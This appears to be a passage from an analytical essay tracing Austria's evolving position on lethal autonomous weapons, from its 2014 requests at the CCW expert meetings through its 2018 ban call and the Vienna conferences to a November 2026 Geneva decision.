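A government could support one of these steps and oppose another. Arkin, the roboticist who thought robots could reduce casualties, told the 2014 meeting that a ban would be premature but backed a moratorium until states had agreed on what they were regulating. Egypt wanted a moratorium while the CCW worked towards a prohibition. Spain thought it premature to propose even a moratorium before states had settled its scope.

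### Austria's requests in 2014

On 13 May 2014 Austria said it favoured "further discussion in relevant fora" and encouraged non-governmental organisations to foster public debate. The plural "fora" was probably deliberate, since Wareham's account of the closing session lists Austria with Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand as states that wanted to discuss the issue in other forums as well as the CCW. This would have let discussion continue if the CCW stalled, but Austria was still asking only for discussion.

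Austria went much further on 16 May. According to Wareham's summary, it called on governments to freeze current programmes and not start new ones. This amounted to a moratorium on development, although she did not use that word. Simon-Michel's report on the meeting listed a moratorium on research among the options delegates had raised, along with exchanges of information, best practices and a preemptive ban.

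It is unclear which programmes Austria wanted frozen. Wareham's previous sentence is about weapons without meaningful human control, so Austria presumably meant programmes to build those. But most delegations thought such weapons did not exist, and none openly said it was developing them. Wareham also does not say how long the freeze would last or what legal form it would take. Governments could have stopped their programmes without a treaty, and later agreed on a ban or resumed work. She does not mention the freeze in her summaries for 2015 and 2016.

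Austria had a better opportunity to ask for something stronger at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2014, which decided the next mandate. The campaign had recommended a formal Group of Governmental Experts, but Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* lists Austria among the states that supported further informal meetings, with deeper discussion than in May. Austria also welcomed the parallel debate in bodies such as the Human Rights Council and stressed meaningful human control over attacks.

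Delegations could ask for a treaty at that meeting, and Cuba called for a legally binding instrument on military drones. But according to the Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014), governments could agree only that autonomous weapons needed more study, and Russia doubted the point of discussing legal regulation of "virtual technology" that had no working models.

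The United Nations list of participants shows that Hajnoczi headed Austria's delegation at this meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* lists statements by Austria in both the general debate and the session on autonomous weapons, but does not name the speaker of either. His delegation asked for more informal talks.

### A formal group in 2015, a quoted ban call in 2016

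By 17 April 2015 Austria wanted a Group of Governmental Experts, which it said "provides a more authoritative basis for the work". It wanted legal questions examined, including national weapons reviews and the Martens Clause, a long-standing part of the law of war. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

Austria's request for a formal group is little evidence of the outcome it wanted, because governments and campaigners with very different aims made the same request. At least a dozen states supported the group. Pakistan wanted it to report to the 2016 Review Conference and also called for a protocol banning the weapons. Germany wanted the group to "discuss and propose transparency measures". Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that the purpose of the whole process "should be a new CCW Protocol VI banning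 fully autonomous weapons".

As far as Wareham's summary shows, Austria did not propose a specific outcome that week, though other delegations did. Chile suggested an additional protocol, and Ghana wanted a convention that would regulate the weapons and ban the production of those that could not meet legal standards. Croatia, whose view of human control was much like Austria's, said that states should not lose sight of a future legally binding instrument.

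Austria came closest to endorsing a ban in the opening debate of the third meeting, on 11 April 2016. It drew attention to a report that two UN special rapporteurs, Heyns and the rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and association, had sent to the Human Rights Council that February. They recommended that "autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited".

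The recommendation was consistent with Austria's 2014 statement that weapons without such control were contrary to international humanitarian law. Heyns had moved from calling for a moratorium in 2013 to calling for a prohibition in 2016, and Austria could have signalled a similar move by citing him approvingly. But Wareham wrote only that Austria "highlighted" the call, which could mean that Austria supported it, sympathised with it or wanted the meeting to discuss it. The rapporteurs' sentence also does not specify whether states should use a treaty, national laws or both.

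### The campaign's lists

Five states explicitly called for a ban at the May 2014 meeting: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them in 2015, and Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua did so at the April 2016 meeting. By the end of that meeting Wareham counted 14 supporters, these 13 and Zimbabwe. Neither Austria nor any other member of the European Union was on the list.

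Austria's absence from the campaign's list is the best evidence that it had not asked for a ban. The campaign wanted as many supporters as possible and was unlikely to overlook a European government. It was also well placed to know Austria's position, because Judith Majlath, who directed an Austrian group working against landmines and cluster munitions, was part of the campaign's delegation in 2014. A government did not have to do much to qualify. Chile's representative, for example, endorsed a ban during a session on human rights and told the campaigners to "put us on the list".

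Mexico had started from a position similar to Austria's. In 2014 it supported talks in the CCW and elsewhere, and wanted further discussion of human control. In 2015 it again asked for more discussion and said the debate need not stay within the CCW. On 13 April 2016 it announced that it favoured "the negotiation of a legally-binding instrument to preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons", and added that the negotiations need not take place in the CCW.

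Mexico named the instrument, its purpose and a possible alternative to the CCW. Austria had specified none of these when it referred to the rapporteurs two days earlier. Austria may have hoped, as the campaign did, that a formal group would eventually lead to a treaty, and may have thought it unwise to demand one from a body that worked by consensus. No document shows that Austria adopted this tactic, though it would have been a sensible one.

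### Does requiring human control amount to a ban?

An argument by Human Rights Watch and IHRC implies that Austria effectively supported a ban without calling for one. They argued that people should control individual attacks as well as overall operations, and that states could guarantee this only by prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without such control. Wareham made the same argument when she equated the demand for control with a ban.

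This argument works if the definition of the weapon already includes the absence of control, because nobody could then use the weapon and satisfy the requirement. Moyes proposed such a definition in 2016, describing LAWS as "weapons systems with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control". Japan and Poland also preferred to define the weapons that way. The argument is weaker if the definition depends on what the machine can do, because a commander might control a very capable weapon by limiting where and for how long it operates.

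Even on Moyes's definition, a duty to control attacks does not obviously forbid building and storing a weapon. The campaign wanted to prohibit development and production as well as use. It could argue that states will be tempted to use whatever they have built, which is a good practical reason for a wider ban, but a government could accept the duty of control without accepting that argument.

In April 2016, the Netherlands announced that it did not support the deployment of weapons without meaningful human control but could not support a moratorium. It promised to review the policy after five years. It also considered existing international humanitarian law sufficient. The Dutch government could, without contradiction, refuse to deploy such weapons, allow research to continue and see no need for a new treaty.

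Germany had gone further in 2015. It said that it would not accept an autonomous system alone deciding over life and death, and therefore ruled out developing or acquiring LAWS. Yet it proposed that a formal group work on transparency. Wareham was frustrated that governments with no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons did not support the "logical conclusion" of a ban. She may have been right that they ought to support one, but her complaint confirms that they had not asked for it.

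Austria's position also differed in part from the Dutch one. In 2014 it requested a freeze on programmes as well as deployment, which the Netherlands could not accept two years later. In that respect Austria was closer to the campaign. Austria also said that weapons without meaningful human control already violated the law. That claim could support a new treaty to make the rule clearer and easier to apply, or it could imply that a treaty would be redundant.

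At informal UN consultations, Austria (2025) explained why it considered a treaty necessary. It said that any weapon that cannot comply with international law is already prohibited, but that "additional law is required" to clarify and complement rules designed for humans. It described meaningful human control as a precondition for lawful use. This argument connects the legal requirement of control to the demand for new law, but Austria made it publicly long after the expert meetings, and the summaries of 2014–2016 do not contain it.

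### The formal group and the ban call of 2018

In December 2016, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference established the Group of Governmental Experts, the forum Austria had asked for, but it did not start treaty negotiations. Delegations had recommended in April that such a group explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". Wareham called the proposal unambitious and warned against a long process with a weak result or none.

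By August 2017, 19 states had called for a ban, according to *Keeping Control*, a survey of European governments' positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The formal group first met that November. The campaign added Austria to its list in April 2018, two years after Austria drew attention to the rapporteurs' recommendation.

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. Human control had also been the subject of Austria's 2015 working paper. The CCW did not adopt the proposal because members that opposed new law could block consensus.

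The ban call and the joint proposal both came after Tichy-Fisslberger had succeeded Hajnoczi in Geneva in December 2017, so neither was something he said at the expert meetings. He could have helped to prepare the change in position before he left, or influenced it afterwards from another post. But a search found no document connecting him with either step, so there is no good basis for crediting him with the decision.

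Austria kept its new position. In March 2019, Austria told the expert group that it was entering "a critical year in the CCW" (Austria, 2019). At the General Assembly that autumn, Austria, China, Cuba, Ecuador and Guatemala were among the states repeating calls for a treaty to prohibit the weapons, according to the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots. Their aims still differed. China wanted states to agree first on how to define the weapons and which of them the treaty would cover.

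### Vienna, New York and the decision of November 2026

Because the CCW could not agree on negotiations, Austria also sought support elsewhere. It hosted a conference on human control over autonomous weapons in September 2021, and in October 2022 it delivered a joint statement for 70 states at the General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* says the statement recognised the need for internationally agreed rules, including prohibitions and regulations. Some of the 70 disagreed about the form those rules should take, so Austria still had to set aside its demand for a treaty to speak for a broad group.

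In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 on Austria's initiative and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In its reply, Austria promised to promote negotiations on a binding instrument. In 2024 the Assembly adopted another resolution, which provided for informal consultations in New York in 2025. These resolutions let states outside the CCW join the discussion, but they did not open treaty negotiations.

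Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg chaired the second Vienna conference, which 144 states attended on 29–30 April 2024. In his closing summary, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, he found "strong convergence" on prohibiting autonomous weapons that are ethically unacceptable or cannot be used lawfully, and on regulating the rest. By then Austria wanted a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and permit others under conditions. Days later, in *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024), Human Rights Watch urged governments to start negotiating a treaty to "ban and regulate" the weapons.

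Other Austrian officials have made the case since. Caroline Wörgötter, a counsellor in Hajnoczi's delegation in November 2014, said on Austria's behalf on 24 October 2025 that a legal framework with "clear red lines" remained a priority for the country. Kmentt, who ran the foreign ministry's disarmament department during the expert meetings, now holds Hajnoczi's old post in Geneva. The remarks in Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, come from a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for the Asia-Pacific.

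On 21 November 2026 governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Experts have two years to draw up the text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
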